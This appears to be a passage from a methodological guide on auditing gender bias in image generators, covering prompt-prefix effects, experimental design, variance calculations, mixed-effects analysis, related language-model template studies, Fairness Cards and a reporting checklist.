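| Language model told to favour the target gender | 85% | 73% | 46% | 41% |
| Search with $\lambda = 100$ | 91% | 76% | 66% | 42% |

(The last two methods wrote separate prompts for men and for women.)

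The debiased model looked balanced on the hand-written prompts but produced 76% men on the prompts from the search. This is good evidence that a model can pass a standard test and still fail on other wordings. However, asking a language model for prompts that favour men worked nearly as well as the search. The search had a clearer advantage in finding prompts that favoured women on the original model, but on the debiased model its prompts produced fewer women than the hand-written ones did.

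In another test, the occupation stayed fixed while a search selected the words after it. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the search found some descriptions that produced images of doctors who were 82% male and others that produced 78% female.

Some of the prompts may not have been neutral. One published example mentions a doctor's commitment to "her patient's well-being", and another gives an engineer a red dress. The occupation tests also used a fixed opening, "A photo of a person working as a", and searched only the later words, so they don't identify the worst prefix.

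*MineTheGap* (2025) looks for a broader kind of bias, in which a prompt's pictures leave out plausible interpretations of the prompt. It compares those pictures with pictures generated from variations of the prompt that a language model wrote. This can reveal gaps that the auditor did not think to measure, such as a missing setting.

An auditor with a short list of prefixes can test them all instead of searching, but the most extreme result will usually be exaggerated. Suppose the true share of women is 50% for each of 20 prefixes, and the auditor makes 50 pictures with each. By chance alone, the highest measured share will average about 63%. The auditor should therefore test the prefix that looks worst again with new seeds and report the second result.

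### Designing the test

Suppose an auditor wants to compare two open models on 20 occupations.

1. Cross every prefix with every occupation and model. With five prefixes, a no-prefix condition and 50 seeds, this takes 12,000 pictures. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* used such a design and reported each prompt separately, so readers can see how much the portrait prompt differed from the others.

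2. Include prompts with no prefix, such as "a nurse". These show what each prefix changes relative to the model's default. They are not a neutral baseline, because the model then chooses its own mixture of photographs, paintings and drawings.

3. Change one part of the prompt at a time. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) applies this rule to stereotypes, with sets of three prompts that share a scene and differ at one point. To separate the effects of a prefix and a suffix, the auditor needs all four combinations of "a photo of" or "a portrait of" with or without "at work".

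4. Use the same seeds for every prefix where the software allows it. Dehouche and Dehouche found that a fixed seed preserved some facial features even when they changed "woman" to "man". Using different seeds for each occupation prevents a few odd seeds from affecting them all.

5. Fix the prefixes, occupations and method of analysis before looking at the gender results. A pilot can check which prefixes give usable pictures, but its pictures should not count in the final results.

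6. Record every dropped picture by prefix, with the reason. Reasons include an empty scene, several people, a hidden face, an uncertain label and a service's refusal to make the picture. If women and men drop out at different rates, the counted female share will be wrong.

7. Label a random sample of pictures by hand for each prefix. The labellers should see pictures from all the prefixes in random order.

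An audit that changes only one word at a time can miss effects that depend on several words. Lin, Monteiro Paes and colleagues (*Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models*, 2023) replaced words in Stable Diffusion prompts and measured how the share of women in the pictures changed. For "a respected doctor at the hospital", replacing "doctor" raised the share from 16% to 53%. But for "the ceo of a fortune 500 company", every picture showed a man whichever single word they replaced, and women appeared only when they replaced two words at once. The four combinations in step 3 would reveal any similar effect between a prefix and a suffix.

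Using the same seeds with both prefixes can make a comparison much more precise. Suppose 100 images made with one prefix show 40 women, and 100 made with another show 55. If the two sets used different seeds, the standard error of the 15-point difference would be about 7.0 percentage points. If they used the same seeds, and changing the prefix turned a man into a woman for 20 seeds and a woman into a man for five, it would be about 4.8 points. Sharing seeds between different models may help less, because the same seed need not produce similar pictures.

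*Strike a POSE* separates development from testing by using one set of seeds to find patterns, another to adjust its method and a third only to report how well the method works. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* divides occupations instead of seeds. It describes its 30 test occupations as distinct from the ten used to develop the method, but "librarian" is on both lists. This overlap is unlikely to change the averages much, but it is easy to avoid.

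The hand-labelled sample must include enough women and men to estimate the classifier's accuracy on each. If only 10% of the pictures made with a prefix show women, a random sample of 100 will contain about ten women. An accuracy of 90% measured on ten women has a standard error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for 50 women. CLEAM, the correction for mislabelled pictures, requires these accuracies for each prefix.

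### How many prefixes to use

An audit's result is uncertain because it uses a limited number of pictures and a limited number of prefixes. If the auditor samples $k$ prefixes and makes $n$ pictures with each, the error variance of the average female share is approximately

$$\text{error variance} \approx \frac{t^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{kn}$$

Here $p$ is the average female share and $t$ is the standard deviation of the true female share across prefixes. The first term is the variance from the choice of prefixes, and the second is the variance from random differences between pictures. The standard error is the square root of their sum.

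For 1,000 pictures in total, with $t$ at 10 percentage points and $p$ at 0.5, the results are:

| Prefixes | Pictures per prefix | Error from prefixes | Error from pictures | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.0 points | 1.6 points | 10.1 points |
| 5 | 200 | 4.5 points | 1.6 points | 4.7 points |
| 20 | 50 | 2.2 points | 1.6 points | 2.7 points |

Dividing the same number of pictures among five prefixes instead of using one cuts the standard error by more than half. Making 10,000 pictures with one prefix reduces it only from 10.1 points to 10.0. However, using more prefixes makes the result for each one less precise. With 20 prefixes, each result has a standard error of about 7 points, so an auditor who wants to compare particular prefixes should use fewer of them or make more pictures.

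A $t$ of 10 points is realistic for a set of occupations. The average female shares for the four prompts in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* had a standard deviation of 8 points on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Gupta and Brown's templates varied by a similar amount on the three newer models, after a rough allowance for sampling noise. Some of these prompts differ in their suffix as well as their prefix, so the variation between prefixes alone could be smaller.

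The female share can vary far more for a single occupation. For attorneys, it had a standard deviation of 23 points across the same four prompts. If $t$ were 23 and the auditor used five prefixes, the standard error would be over 10 points no matter how many pictures the auditor made.

The formula applies when the auditor draws the prefixes at random from a defined population, such as all the opening phrases in a log, weighted by use. Most auditors choose their prefixes by hand. Their average then describes only those prefixes, and its error, 1.6 points in the example, comes only from the pictures. That result is valid, but the auditor shouldn't present it as the model's female share for prompts in general. Including near-synonyms such as "photo of" and "photograph of" would also make $t$ look too small, so the result would seem more general than it is.

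Even with random sampling, five prefixes give only a rough estimate of $t$. If their true shares have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard deviation across the whole population of prefixes could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 29 points, assuming the shares follow a bell curve. A 95% confidence interval should allow for this uncertainty, which widens it from about ±9 points to ±13.

### Analyzing the results

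A mixed-effects model is a statistical method that can analyze all the pictures together. For this design, a simple version is

$$\log(\text{odds of a woman}) = \text{base} + \text{model} + \text{occupation} + \text{prefix} + (\text{prefix}\times\text{model})$$

A mixed-effects logistic regression estimates a separate effect for each image model and occupation, because the auditor wants to know about those in particular. It treats the prefixes as a sample from a larger group and estimates how much their effects vary across that group. When a prefix has few pictures, the regression moves its estimate towards the average, so that one odd batch has less influence. Using odds instead of percentages avoids making balanced occupations look more sensitive just because their percentages have more room to change. A fuller version would let the prefix effect vary by occupation and account for shared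 seeds.

The last term is the prefix-by-model interaction, which measures whether a prefix affects image models differently. For example, the word "corporate" lowered the female share in FLUX.1-dev but raised it in SDXL. Using the same prefixes for both models cancels out effects that are equal in both, but it does not remove an interaction from the comparison. If the interaction is large enough to change which model shows more women, the auditor should report a separate ranking for each prefix.

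### The same problem in tests of language models

Researchers also use templates to test language models for bias. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded templates from earlier studies while keeping the meaning similar. A few language-processing experts reviewed the new wordings. The team then tested them on four tasks with versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model.

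One task was to judge whether a sentence expressed a positive or negative emotion. For each template, the team tested whether the model's scores differed significantly between sentences about men and about women. The conclusion changed for 13 of the 40 reworded templates. A significant difference disappeared in nine, appeared in three and reversed direction in one. A small change can move a result across the threshold for significance, so this count may exaggerate the instability.

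The results for filling in a missing word are harder to dismiss. With the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", the model associated 22% of positive traits more strongly with men. Replacing "is" with "was" raised that share to 67%, and replacing it with "can be described as" lowered the share to 6%. Across the four tasks, changes in average bias scores ranged from an 81% decrease to a 162% increase.

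These experiments show that the problem also occurs outside image generation, and that reusing a well-known template does not make a result reliable. They don't measure how much a prefix affects an image generator.

### Fairness Cards

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers can't build on one another's fairness results unless they disclose how they tested the model. They propose a standard document, the Fairness Card, to accompany any claim that a model is fairer or any release of a model that people compare or use.

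The demonstration of the problem used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text model. The model was asked for four kinds of writing about Christian and Muslim women and men in four occupations, and its 3,200 responses were searched for stereotyped words. The table shows the highest rate among the four groups of people.

| Kind of writing | Highest rate of stereotyped words |
|---|---|
| Description of a job applicant | 6.5% |
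| Continuation of a story | 23% |
| Notes on a workplace incident | 13% |
| Human-resources memo | 4% |

If an auditor set the alarm threshold at 5%, every group would exceed it in the stories and none would in the memos. The gap between 4% and 6.5% could easily be chance, because each rate comes from about 200 responses, but the gap between 4% and 23% could not. However, a story and a memo are different tasks, so this experiment shows the effect of changing the whole request more than of rewording it. For image prompts, that is closer to comparing paintings with photographs than to comparing "a photo of" with "a picture of".

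A full Fairness Card has eight required fields:

- the model, its version and the system around it
- the intended use
- the harms that the test covers
- the groups of people and how the auditor defined them
- the test procedure, including prompts, paraphrases, seeds, sample sizes, settings and refusals
- the measures, the labelling method and any pass mark
- attempts to reduce bias and their side effects
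- plans for monitoring the model after release

For academic papers, Vladimirova and colleagues suggest a shorter card that focuses on the test. The procedure field matters most for prefixes. An auditor could complete it by writing only "we used several templates", but should list the exact prompts and the result for each.

One objection to Fairness Cards is that a company could complete every field, choose prompts on which its model does well and cite the card as proof of fairness. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that the card standardizes disclosure rather than the definition of fairness, so critics can see and dispute the company's choices. But they acknowledge that companies could still select favourable prompts. The card shows which prefixes a company reported, but not which ones it tried and left out. Publishing the list of prefixes before the test would help, as would letting an independent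 auditor choose some of them.

### Reporting checklist

An audit report should include:

- the question and the population of prompts that the result is meant to describe
- every prompt in full, including the no-prefix condition, and how the auditor chose the prefixes
- the date when the auditor fixed the wording, and any prefixes tried and rejected
- the model version, access route, test dates, settings and seeds
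- any rewritten prompts that a service returned
- the number of pictures requested, refused, dropped and counted for each prefix
- the classifier's accuracy on women and on men for each prefix, from hand-labelled pictures
- the female share for each prefix and model, as well as the average
- a standard error, with a statement of whether it covers other prefixes or only the ones tested
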